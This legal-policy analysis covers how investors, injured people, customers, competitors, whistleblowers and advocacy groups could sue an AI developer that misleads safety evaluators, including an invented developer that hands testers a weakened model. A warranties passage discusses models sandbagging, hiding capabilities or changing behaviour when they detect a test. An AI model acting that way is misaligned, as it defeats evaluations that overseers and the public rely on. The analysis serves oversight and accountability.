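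*Macquarie* bars these suits over pure silence, so a developer that never mentions biological tests is safer from them than one that publishes only the standard trial. The SEC can still act against a listed company that omits information its rules require.

### What investors could test in the Cruise case

A suit over driverless cars shows which claims about a technology a court will examine. Two pension funds that had bought General Motors shares sued GM, its subsidiary Cruise and several executives over statements about Cruise's cars. In March 2025, Judge Shalina Kumar let part of the case proceed (*In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, published on FindLaw). At this stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true, so the ruling does not show that anyone committed fraud.

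| Claim | Ruling in March 2025 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The cars were "fully driverless" | Dismissed | In context, this meant that no safety driver sat in the car, which was true |
| The cars had "Level 4" autonomy | Could proceed against Cruise and two of its executives | The alleged facts contradicted the published definition, and both executives had received the relevant data |
| The cars operated with "the human out of the loop" | Dismissed | Plausibly false, but nothing showed that the executive who said it knew this |
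| The cars were safer than human drivers | Dismissed | The funds gave no figures for human drivers |
| After hitting a pedestrian in October 2023, a car stopped | Could proceed against Cruise and its chief executive | They allegedly knew that the car had then dragged her about 20 feet |

"Level 4" comes from a scale published by the engineering body SAE. A Level 4 car must do all the driving within its set conditions and bring itself to a safe stop if something goes wrong. The judge could compare that definition with the funds' allegations that remote staff directed Cruise's cars 2–4% of the time and that the cars often stalled in traffic.

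Few AI terms have an agreed definition, but developers write their own. When a developer announces that its model is below the "high" threshold in its safety framework, investors can compare the framework's definition of "high" with the test logs. The dismissed claim about human drivers also suggests that the evidence an investor needs depends on the comparison the developer made. An investor who challenges "safer than competing models" needs the competitors' results, but one who challenges "no meaningful uplift" can use the developer's own figures for people who had only a search engine.

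The funds also had to show what each speaker knew. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, chaired Cruise's board and received regular updates, but the funds could not show she had seen the data that contradicted "Level 4". Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and its chief operating officer, Wayne West, received monthly reports on how often remote staff intervened. In a suit against an AI developer, the list of people who received the results of the unrestricted trial could be just as important.

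Pao and colleagues read the case as a warning that reports to regulators can expose gaps in a company's public statements. Cruise told some regulators about the dragging but left it out of its account to journalists, and disclosed it publicly only when California suspended its permit. This contrast helped the funds, but the judge relied more on a law firm's investigation, which Cruise had released, when assessing state of mind. The investigators found that Vogt had insisted on approving any video or statement for the media.

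The confidential risk summaries that developers send to California could expose a similar contradiction. But investors normally can't demand those summaries until they defeat a motion to dismiss, so a whistleblower or a public investigation may have to reveal the contradiction first.

The judge dismissed the remaining claims against GM and its officers in February 2026, according to an announcement by GM's lawyers, Paul, Weiss' *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026). Those claims concerned statements about how soon Cruise could make money. GM and its officers had not made those statements, and the funds had conceded that each defendant was liable only for its own. Shareholders of a large technology company should therefore check whether the parent or its AI subsidiary made the claim about the model.

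### Why Anthropic's listing widens this route

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and listed its shares in November. The listing, which is not evidence of wrongdoing, lets many more people buy the shares and gives them claims that private investors usually lack.

Under Rule 10b-5, a private investor must prove they relied on a false statement. People who buy on a stock exchange can usually invoke a presumption from *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988) that the market price reflects important public statements. This presumption makes class actions practical, because thousands of buyers do not each have to prove they read a safety report.

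Section 11 of the Securities Act gives buyers a second claim that does not require proof of scienter. *Macquarie*'s rule on silence does not protect a company that omitted a required fact from its registration statement. Suppose a developer sells shares at $100 with a misleading account of its tests in that statement, and the shares are worth $70 when a buyer sues. The buyer can claim up to $30 per share, minus any part of the fall that the company proves had another cause. Buyers must sue within a year of when they should have discovered the error, and no later than three years after the offering.

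Directors and underwriters can also be liable under Section 11, though they have a defence if they investigated with reasonable care. An expert can be liable too if it consents to being named in the registration statement as the source of a report used there. An evaluator has reason to be careful about letting a developer cite its findings to investors in this way. Even if the developer misled it, the evaluator would have to prove that it had reasonable grounds to believe its own report to avoid liability.

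Section 11 covers only the registration statement, so a false safety report can support a claim only if the company repeated or incorporated it there. Buyers must also trace their shares to that registration statement, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack Technologies, LLC v. Pirani* (2023). Bloomberg Government's *Coinbase Trims Investor Suit, Loses Listing Appeal Bid* (2025) reports that the Slack ruling made it harder to sue over direct listings, in which registered and unregistered shares can trade together from the first day. Tracing is easier after a conventional offering like Anthropic's, at least until insiders start selling unregistered shares.

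A developer's own warnings are another obstacle, because someone who bought shares after being warned of danger can hardly claim that it was never disclosed. Anthropic's filing has more than 90 pages of warnings, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes one about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

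But a warning that something *could* happen may mislead if it already has. In a 2023 case against Facebook, the Ninth Circuit let investors sue over a warning that outsiders might misuse users' data, because Facebook allegedly knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. By the same reasoning, a developer that already had the 45% result could mislead investors by warning that a future model might help someone make a pathogen. The investors would still have to show that the undisclosed result mattered to them. Their best evidence would be a fall in the share price when the result became public, perhaps because customers left or the company had to withdraw the model.

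### People injured by a model

A person hurt in an attack can sue the developer for negligence without having read its safety report. They must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused their injury. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for claims over harm from large general-purpose models.

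In such a suit, the misled evaluation is evidence and need not be a legal wrong in itself. The hidden trial would show that the developer knew of the danger. It would also weaken the obvious defence that outside experts had found the model safe, because those experts had not seen the worst result.

California law offers a more direct claim. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), several school districts wrote glowing references for an administrator without mentioning complaints of sexual misconduct against him. Another school hired him, and a 13-year-old student there alleged that he had assaulted her. The California Supreme Court let her sue the districts. She had never read the references, but it was enough that her school had relied on them and that the districts could foresee physical harm to students.

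A victim of a biological attack could compare the misled evaluator to the school. If the developer gave METR only the standard trial, and METR's finding led the developer's board or a customer to go ahead with the model, the victim could argue that the lie foreseeably endangered the public. The comparison is imperfect because the school directly controlled whether the man worked with children, while an evaluator usually cannot stop a release.

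Many of these claims fail on causation. The victim must show that the attacker used this model, that it supplied help the attacker could not easily have found elsewhere, and that a careful developer would have prevented the attacker from getting that help. The developer would also argue that the attacker is to blame. That argument is weaker when the crime is the very danger that called for care, such as the danger measured by a test of whether novices can make a pathogen.

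Product-liability law may help people whom a chatbot injures directly, though courts have not settled whether such software counts as a product. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT had design defects and inadequate warnings, and that OpenAI breached California's Unfair Competition Law (National Law Review, *Raine v. OpenAI*). *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025) reports that seven more product-liability suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025.

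Business Law Today's *Show Me Your System Cards* uses *Raine* to show how both sides in AI cases now cite system cards. A plaintiff can use a card to prove the company knew of a risk, and the company can use it to show its safeguards were adequate. A developer that left its worst result out of the card would lose much of that defense once the result emerged. A failure-to-warn claim would do little for the victim of a biological attack, though, because the attacker would have ignored the warning.

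In the EU, a product-liability directive that expressly covers software is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include unpublished test results. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the manufacturer could rebut that presumption.

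### Business customers

A business that bought access to the model has a contract, so its simplest claim is breach of warranty. Like an evaluator suing over its own contract, the business need not prove scienter if the developer broke a promise to disclose every test. A statement in a safety report is a less reliable basis for a claim, because contracts often limit the customer to the promises in the written agreement.

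Standard terms usually give customers very little legal recourse. Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing* examined the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. All five supplied their services "as is", disclaimed warranties of quality, reliability and accuracy, and excluded liability for most kinds of damages. Large customers can negotiate better terms. Fortnow and Kim argue in *Contract and Commercial Law Challenges with AI Products and Services* that until AI has its own regulations, courts should not enforce take-it-or-leave-it contracts that remove the ordinary protections of commercial and injury law.

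The contract may also limit damages. Suppose a university pays $300,000 a year for the model, learns about the 45% result and spends $500,000 moving its courses to another system. If the contract caps liability at one year's fees, the university can recover at most $300,000 for breach. Courts generally refuse to apply such a cap to deliberate fraud, but the university would then have to prove scienter.

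Ordinary warranties deal with what the seller knows and the buyer does not. Model sandbagging is different because the model may have misled them both. In an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law and Technology*, the attorneys Irvin, Pryor, Chang and Wiley argue that a warranty can still decide in advance who bears the loss. As Gilbert + Tobin summarise it, the developer would promise that it:

- has not taken steps that induce, enable or permit sandbagging;
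- has not learned, from its own tests or from anyone else, that the model has sandbagged or could;
- has not deployed a model that sandbags;
- has reasonable safeguards for detecting, investigating and correcting sandbagging.

The third promise makes the developer pay even if nobody could have discovered the problem, while the fourth requires only reasonable care. Gilbert + Tobin object that any advanced model is capable of sandbagging, so building one unavoidably "permits" it. On that reading, no developer could honestly make the first promise, and no developer that had read the published research could honestly make the second.

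A narrower warranty would be easier to sign and enforce. The law firm Reed Smith, advising buyers of AI companies, suggests a promise that the seller has not designed, trained, fine-tuned or instructed a system to hide its capabilities during an evaluation. This covers sandbagging by the developer, and the buyer can check it against training records. A second promise covers mechanisms that detect tests and change the model's behaviour, whether or not anyone intended them. Reed Smith also recommends letting the buyer run its own adversarial tests before the sale and holding back part of the price for 18 to 24 months to cover AI-related claims. A large customer for a model could ask for similar terms, with refunds instead of a held-back payment.

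### Competitors

The Lanham Act, a federal law on trademarks and false advertising, lets a company sue a rival for misleading commercial claims about either company's products. The company does not have to prove that the rival knew the claim was misleading or intended to deceive anyone. Under *Lexmark International, Inc. v. Static Control Components, Inc.* (2014), it must show that the claim harmed its sales or reputation. Consumers cannot sue under the Act, even if they were deceived.

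Suppose a second developer honestly publishes an alarming pathogen result, and the university rejects its model in favour of the one advertised as offering "no meaningful uplift". The second developer could point to a lost sale. It could also prove falsity more easily if the advertisement said that "tests show" the model is safe, because courts let a plaintiff win by proving that the tests do not establish what the advertiser says they do.

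The main obstacle to a false advertising suit is often showing that the misleading statement was commercial advertising. A private answer to the evaluator METR is not, and a technical report may not be either. In *ONY, Inc. v. Cornerstone Therapeutics, Inc.* (2013), a maker of a lung treatment for premature babies sued over a journal article that favoured a rival's product. The Second Circuit rejected the claim because the article drew conclusions about an unsettled scientific question from data that the plaintiff did not allege were fabricated. A developer would argue that its safety report is a similar contribution to science. This defence is weaker if the developer never submitted the report to a journal and its sales staff sent it to customers.

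Compulsory disclosure rules do not necessarily prevent a competitor from suing for false advertising. In *POM Wonderful LLC v. Coca-Cola Co.* (2014), the Supreme Court let a juice maker challenge a rival's label under the Lanham Act even though the FDA regulated juice labels. A competitor that wins can obtain an injunction and recover its losses and sometimes the advertiser's profits. But a developer that sues invites demands for its own test records, which may deter competitors that have also misled evaluators.

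### Insiders who sue for the government

The False Claims Act lets a private person, called a relator, sue on the government's behalf, even if that person lost nothing. An engineer, contractor or evaluator's employee could bring the case. The developer must have caused a false claim for federal money, so deceiving CAISI in a free, voluntary test is not enough.

Suppose the developer sells the model to a federal health agency for $2 million. The contract requires the developer to disclose all its biological tests, but it hides the unrestricted trial. The relator files the complaint in secret so that the Justice Department can investigate and decide whether to take over the case. If the court finds that the whole payment was lost, the developer owes three times that amount, or $6 million, plus a penalty of more than $14,000 for each false claim. The relator would receive 15% to 30% of the recovery,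 including $900,000 to $1.8 million of the $6 million. If the model worked well for the agency's purpose, the loss could be much smaller.

Many of these suits fail because the relator cannot show materiality. The best evidence under *Escobar* would be a record of the agency rejecting another model over a similar result.

Courts disagree about whether a company that lied to one agency is liable for payments made by another. *D'Agostino v. ev3, Inc.* (2016) concerned a device for treating malformed blood vessels in the brain. A former salesman alleged that its makers had deceived the FDA to get it approved, and that federal health programmes had paid for it as a result. The First Circuit rejected the claim because the FDA had known about the allegations for years and had not withdrawn approval. Like the Supreme Court in *Buckman*, it did not want a jury to decide what the FDA would have done.

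In *United States ex rel. Campie v. Gilead Sciences, Inc.* (2017), two former employees alleged that Gilead had used ingredients from an unapproved Chinese plant in its HIV drugs and had hidden evidence of contamination. The Ninth Circuit let their suit continue even though the FDA had not withdrawn its approval of the drugs. The court reasoned that an agency may leave a drug on the market for many reasons, and that the parties disputed what officials had known and when. Gilead had also stopped using the ingredients, so the government's later payments were weak evidence about the earlier ones.

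The disagreement would matter if a health agency bought a model because CAISI had found it safe. In the First Circuit, the developer could argue that the claim fails unless CAISI withdraws its finding. The relator would have a better chance in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. But CAISI has no approval to withdraw, so even the First Circuit might give its inaction less weight than the FDA's.

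The government can also end a relator's suit. In 2018 it told the Supreme Court that it would seek to dismiss *Campie* if the case returned to the trial court, partly because requests for documents and testimony would burden the FDA. In *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources, Inc.* (2023), the Court confirmed that the government can usually dismiss such suits over the relator's objection, even if it initially declined to take part. An administration could use the same power to protect an AI company or to avoid questions about the government's own testing.

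### Advocacy groups

California's Unfair Competition Law is the main option for a group that wants to change a developer's conduct without seeking damages. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the unlawful practice. A customer can meet this test fairly easily. In *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court allowed a suit by people who said they had bought locks because of a false "Made in U.S.A." label.

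An advocacy group has usually bought nothing, but it may be able to count its staff's time as a loss that gives it standing to sue. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna Health of California Inc.* (2023), a doctors' organisation said its staff had spent at least 200 hours responding to an insurer's policy on referrals. The California Supreme Court held that this could be enough for standing, as long as the group was responding to a threat to its mission and had not spent the time preparing to sue. An AI safety group that advised schools about a misleading safety report could therefore have standing. An evaluator that spent staff time warning people who had relied on its finding might also have standing.

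The group would then want to borrow SB 53 through the law's unlawful prong. California courts have long allowed private plaintiffs to borrow statutes that give them no right to sue. In *Rose v. Bank of America, N.A.* (2013), customers could base an unfair-competition claim on a federal banking statute even though Congress had repealed its private right of action. Borrowing fails if the legislature has actually barred the private claim or permitted the conduct.

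The developer would argue that only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalty. That restriction does not necessarily bar a group that asks only for an injunction. But if a court let the group base its claim on a violation of the Act, it should also apply the Act's good-faith exception, because a statement the Act excuses does not violate it. The group would still have to show that it spent staff time because of the misleading statement.

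On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco under the Unfair Competition Law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself) and the development of superintelligence among the practices the groups call unlawful. When Bot Mutiny published its report on 13 November, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

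The groups rely heavily on the companies' own warnings and accept them as true. Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". They also cite Anthropic's amended registration statement, in which the company warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A developer that hid its dangerous results would have given the groups fewer admissions to quote, so the suit gives the more candid companies a reason to disclose less.

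The requested order may be harder to obtain than standing. California courts can decline to use the Unfair Competition Law to settle complex economic policy that legislators or regulators are better placed to decide, such as whether to freeze an entire industry. A group with evidence of a hidden trial could seek a much narrower order requiring the developer to correct its safety report and stop advertising the old result. The judge would then need to compare only a few documents and would not have to decide how to regulate AI.

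## Choosing and combining remedies in a worked case

People can use most of these routes at the same time, and one can help or damage another. An employee's evidence may support both a state's suit and an investor's. But questioning the developer early may prompt someone to delete the test logs. An invented case shows how timing matters and whether the penalties outweigh what a developer can gain by cheating.

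### The case

Larkfield is an invented AI developer in California with a worldwide turnover of $40 billion, listed shares and customers in Europe. In February 2027 it sends a new model to a private evaluator and to CAISI for pathogen tests. It has retrained the copy they receive to be worse at biology, but tells them in its covering letters that this is the release version. Both testers find that the model gives novices little help. On 1 March, Larkfield quotes their findings in its safety report and releases the stronger version. Honest testing and fixing the problems it revealed would have delayed the release by 90 days. The early release earns Larkfield an extra $500 million in profit, or about $5.6 million a day.

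This is easier to prove than a misleading claim about "meaningful uplift", because a court can check the company's files to see which version Larkfield supplied.

One engineer knows from the start, because the head of testing told her in writing to prepare the weaker copy. The evaluator becomes suspicious on 12 April, when it asks the public model its old questions and gets much better answers. But a new tool could also explain the difference. CAISI and the European Commission have noticed nothing.

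### Who can act, and how soon

In the first week, the evaluator can save its records, warn readers that its finding may not apply to the released model, and report to California's attorney general and CAISI. Larkfield will also see a public warning and learn that someone suspects it. So if the evaluator knows an insider has written proof, it should give the authorities a few days to secure the logs before it publishes the warning. It should not wait weeks, because the dangerous model is already on sale.

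The engineer should see a lawyer, then report to the attorney general and the SEC. US whistleblower law protects those reports much better than a disclosure to the evaluator. She should report to the SEC promptly, because a tip generally qualifies for an award only if she sends it before investigators question her about the subject.

Nobody outside Larkfield can be sure of stopping the model that quickly. California could use the engineer's evidence to ask a judge for a temporary restraining order. The US Commerce Department can act fast with export controls. On 12 June 2026 it used them to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. But export controls fit this problem poorly because they restrict who can use a model, so they would not necessarily keep Larkfield's model away from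 an attacker in the United States.

Within a month, California can subpoena the logs, and the Commission can ask Larkfield for the hash of the model that each evaluator tested. If Larkfield answers truthfully, it will reveal the switch and probably a breach of the EU AI Act's duty to evaluate the model, while a false answer would itself be a breach. The Commission can then demand access to the released model and run the test that Larkfield avoided.

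Within a year, California could have sued, the Commission could have sent Larkfield its preliminary findings, and prosecutors could have charged the head of testing with lying to CAISI. Investors could have filed a class action, but a judge might not yet have decided whether it can proceed.

| Goal | Most useful routes | Realistic timing | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping deployment | California injunction; interim measures by the Commission | Weeks | Officials need evidence of urgent danger as well as of a lie |
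| Obtaining a true test | Commission access to the model; a court order enforcing the evaluator's contract | One to several months | Few independent experts; vague contract terms |
| Punishment | Federal prosecution; Commission fine | More than a year | Proof of intent in the criminal case; slow EU procedure |
| Compensation | Investors' suit; evaluator's contract claim | Often several years | Each claimant must prove a loss of its own |

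Stopping deployment should come first if the released model can help someone make a pathogen. The authorities can still punish Larkfield later, as long as someone preserves the evidence.

### Would the penalties have deterred Larkfield?

A penalty deters a company that cares only about money if the amount, multiplied by the chance of paying it, exceeds the gain. The maximum EU fine is 3% of turnover, which is $1.2 billion for Larkfield. Since the gain is $500 million, that fine deters Larkfield only if it thinks the chance of paying it is above about 42% ($500 million divided by $1.2 billion).

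Larkfield pays the maximum fine only if the Commission discovers the switch, proves a breach and chooses the highest fine. If the chance of discovery is 60%, and the chance of a maximum fine after discovery is 50%, the combined chance is 30%. Larkfield's average cost is then $360 million, which leaves it $140 million better off on average.

SB 53 would add almost nothing to the cost of the deception. Suppose California proves five violations: the two covering letters, the safety report, a false summary for state officials and a failure to follow Larkfield's own framework. The penalties would total at most $5 million, or 1% of the gain, so Larkfield would profit even if it were certain to be caught.

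| Sanction | Amount | Chance at which it equals the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Five SB 53 violations | $5 million | None |
| EU fine at the rate Facebook paid in 2017 | About $176 million | None |
| California disgorgement of the whole gain | $500 million | 100% |
| Federal criminal fine of twice the gain | $1 billion | 50% |
| Maximum EU fine | $1.2 billion | 42% |
| Maximum EU fine plus disgorgement | $1.7 billion | 29% |

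Disgorgement alone is a weak deterrent because a company that loses only its profit when caught is no worse off than if it had not cheated. It is more useful alongside a fine, though a California court might count only the profit from sales in the state. The last row also holds only if the same discovery leads to both sanctions.

Allowing for a fine below the maximum changes the calculation more than any other refinement. If the Commission tripled Facebook's rate to match the AI Act's higher maximum, the fine would be about $528 million, which would outweigh the gain only if the chance of paying it exceeded 95%. Delay also helps Larkfield. At an interest rate of 8%, a $1.2 billion fine due in five years costs the company about $817 million today, so the chance of paying needed to outweigh the gain rises from 42% to 61%.

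The arithmetic also leaves out damage to Larkfield's reputation, which could cost more than the fines. If investors value the company at $400 billion, a 2% fall in its share price would cost them $8 billion. But the price would fall only if the switch became public, and some customers might welcome the stronger model. Being first to market might also be worth more than $500 million if early customers stay.

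This decision also involves several people within the company, whose incentives differ. The head of testing will receive very little of the $500 million but could go to prison, as two Volkswagen employees did. A 10% chance of prison may deter him even though the same chance of a corporate fine would not deter the board. Prosecuting the people who gave the order could therefore be a stronger deterrent than adding another few million dollars to the company's penalty.

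### Running several cases at once

Federal prosecutors, California and the Commission can all pursue Larkfield over the same events. A company cannot withhold its records on the ground that they might incriminate it, but its employees can refuse to give testimony that might incriminate them. Once prosecutors open a case, the head of testing will probably stop answering California's questions, and a judge may pause the civil suits until the criminal trial ends. California should therefore get the documents and any urgent injunction as early as it can.

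The state also needs its own subpoena, because prosecutors generally cannot share what a grand jury has collected. Under *United States v. Kordel* (1970), the federal government may run civil and criminal cases together but should not bring a civil case solely to gather evidence for a prosecution.

Plaintiffs can use a finding from an earlier case to avoid proving the same point again. In *Parklane Hosiery Co. v. Shore* (1979), the SEC had proved at trial that a company's statement to shareholders was misleading. The Supreme Court held that shareholders in a separate suit could stop the company from disputing the point again. Larkfield's investors could use a judgment or guilty plea in a similar way if it covered the same facts. A settlement without an admission would help them much less, which is one reason companies want such settlements.

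### Deadlines and secrecy

The smallest penalty may also have the shortest deadline. SB 53 does not set a time limit for the attorney general's suit, but California generally allows only one year to sue for a statutory penalty owed to the state. If that rule applies, the deadline for a false statement made on 1 March 2027 is 1 March 2028. The Unfair Competition Law allows four years, so California could still seek an injunction and disgorgement until March 2031.

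Federal prosecutors and the Commission usually have five years to act, though the Commission's investigative steps can extend its deadline. Investors must sue under Rule 10b-5 within two years of when they discovered the fraud, or reasonably should have, and within five years of the violation. If the evaluator publishes its suspicions in April 2027, Larkfield may later argue that the two years began then. An authority that wants to negotiate should first ask Larkfield to sign a tolling agreement, which pauses the deadline during the talks.

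Larkfield will ask for secrecy, and some of its records warrant it. The test answers could help someone make a pathogen, and a leaked copy of the weights would let anyone run the model without safeguards. A court can order the parties to keep these records confidential and let an independent expert examine them. But secrecy should not cover the fact that Larkfield switched the models. Publishing that fact would not help an attacker, and everyone who relied on the evaluators' findings needs to know it.

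### What a settlement should require

Larkfield will probably want to settle before a court establishes what happened. California should insist on a judgment that a court can enforce, because a company that breaks a private agreement risks only another lawsuit. The most important terms are:

- **Retesting.** An evaluator chosen by the state tests the released version, after checking its hash, and a version without safety training. It gets at least the 20 working days that the EU code suggests for most risks, and the state receives every result.
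- **Restricted sales.** Larkfield withdraws the model, or limits access to its biological abilities, until the retest is complete.
- **Corrected publication.** Larkfield states in its safety report, and to everyone who received the original, that the evaluators tested a weaker version. It does not describe this as a "clarification".
- **An outside monitor.** Someone independent compares Larkfield's future statements to evaluators with its test logs and reports to the court.
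- **Personal certification.** A senior executive signs each future statement about which model Larkfield supplied.

The monitor should stay for a set number of major releases as well as a set number of years, since a company could otherwise wait for a short appointment to end before launching its next major model. Boeing's first agreement with prosecutors had no independent monitor, and the Justice Department later found that the company had broken it.

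If sales continue, the daily payment for missing the retesting deadline must exceed $5.6 million, or Larkfield will profit from delay. The authorities should also decide whether to deduct each other's penalties from their own. If the Commission took $500 million off its fine because Larkfield had already paid California that much, the combined maximum would fall from $1.7 billion to $1.2 billion, and the chance of being penalized needed for deterrence would return to 42%.

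### Would the pending federal bills have helped?

In the Larkfield case, the evaluators could not verify the model, nobody could quickly stop its sale, and most penalties were too small. By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted any of the bills that might address these problems.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before each release, with independent organisations doing the verification. If Larkfield had obtained approval with a false model, the regulator could reverse its decision, much as the FDA can withdraw a drug approval. But a licensing system would revive the argument from *Buckman* against private suits for deceiving the agency.

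*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, November 2026) describes three House members' proposed SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Larkfield could not simply send them a weaker copy of its model, but it could still mislead them about which internal version it planned to release. Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months. The proposal would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, but that might not cover a criminal who deliberately uses Larkfield's model to make a pathogen.

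The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) relies more on the developer's own framework. It requires an annual compliance audit and creates licensed verifiers to assess the largest companies. The regulator must revoke a verifier's licence if models it verified prove inadequately safe, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended adequate fixes. A verifier that tested Larkfield's weaker copy could therefore lose its licence for not reporting a danger it never saw. The rule would encourage verifiers to check hashes, but Congress should add an exception for those that made reasonable checks and were still deceived.

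Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the July version would have overridden state safeguards and given whistleblowers no way to report violations. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws.

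Senator Mark Warner's Senate bill, the *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, comes closest to requiring what Larkfield's evaluators lacked. A developer would have to give the National Security Agency the model's weights and the software needed to run it at least 21 days before release. The agency could then compare the submitted model's hash with that of the released version. But it could not block the release or require changes, as the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* points out.

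Warner's penalty is at least $100,000 for each day that a model is available without the agency's security guidance. Larkfield could argue that it had obtained guidance, even though the guidance concerned the weaker copy. It could also avoid enforcement by withdrawing the released model and handing over the right one within seven days of a notice. If the notice arrived on 12 April and Larkfield used all seven days, it would have made about $270 million by then. A better bill would deny the seven-day period to a developer that knowingly supplied the wrong model.

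At $100,000 a day, the penalty would take 5,000 days to reach $500 million. A U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sets a minimum of $1 million a day, which would reach that total in 500 days. The July FRONTIER bill would allow up to $1 million per violation per day, according to its sponsors' summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Five continuing violations could then reach $500 million in 100 days. The AI Kill Switch bill would allow up to $2 million a day, and up to $20 million for defying an emergency shutdown order, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. Only the $20 million figure clearly exceeds Larkfield's daily gain. Legislators could avoid choosing an arbitrary amount by setting the maximum at a multiple of the developer's profit from the deception.

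### Suspending review of the next model

A licensing agency with an AI version of the FDA's Application Integrity Policy could suspend review of Larkfield's next model, which could deter the company more than most of these fines. If each day of delay cost $5.6 million, as it did for the current model, a 90-day pause would cancel the gain. An 18-month pause, which one company on the FDA's list went through, would cost about $3 billion. With a pause that long, Larkfield would lose money on average if the chance of suspension exceeded about 17%.

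The policy depends on the developer needing approval, so it would suit MONITOR better than Warner's bill. It could also be too harsh, since a developer that sent the wrong checkpoint by mistake should not lose $3 billion. The agency could begin with a short pause while outsiders reran the tests, and extend it if the logs showed deliberate deception or the developer refused to hand them over.

### Cost, trade secrets and too many reports

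The FRONTIER bill's supporters answer cost objections by pointing out that it spares smaller companies. Its July text defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, for which compliance would be a small expense. The government's costs are a more serious concern because it needs staff who can recognise a weakened model. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* doubts that either CAISI or a new Commerce office would have enough resources and talent.

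Industry groups also worry about secrecy. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology trade group, told the Washington Examiner (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*) that the audits and data-sharing in an earlier draft could put trade secrets at risk. The concern is strongest for Warner's bill, since another copy of the weights gives thieves another target. Inspecting the model on the developer's own computers would reduce that risk. But leaving access to the developer's discretion would not solve the Larkfield problem. A coalition letter published by ARI (2026) argued that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

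Broad reporting rules could overwhelm officials with paperwork, as the Supreme Court feared in *Buckman*. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident in the July FRONTIER bill require no harm. Developers would have 72 hours to report them. One kind is any loss of control of a frontier model, so the more than 80 episodes that OpenAI admitted to California could each have led to an urgent report. None of the four kinds covers a developer that gives evaluators the wrong model. A one-page declaration identifying the tested and released versions and listing any differences between them would add much less paperwork. It would have forced Larkfield either to reveal the switch or to lie again in writing.
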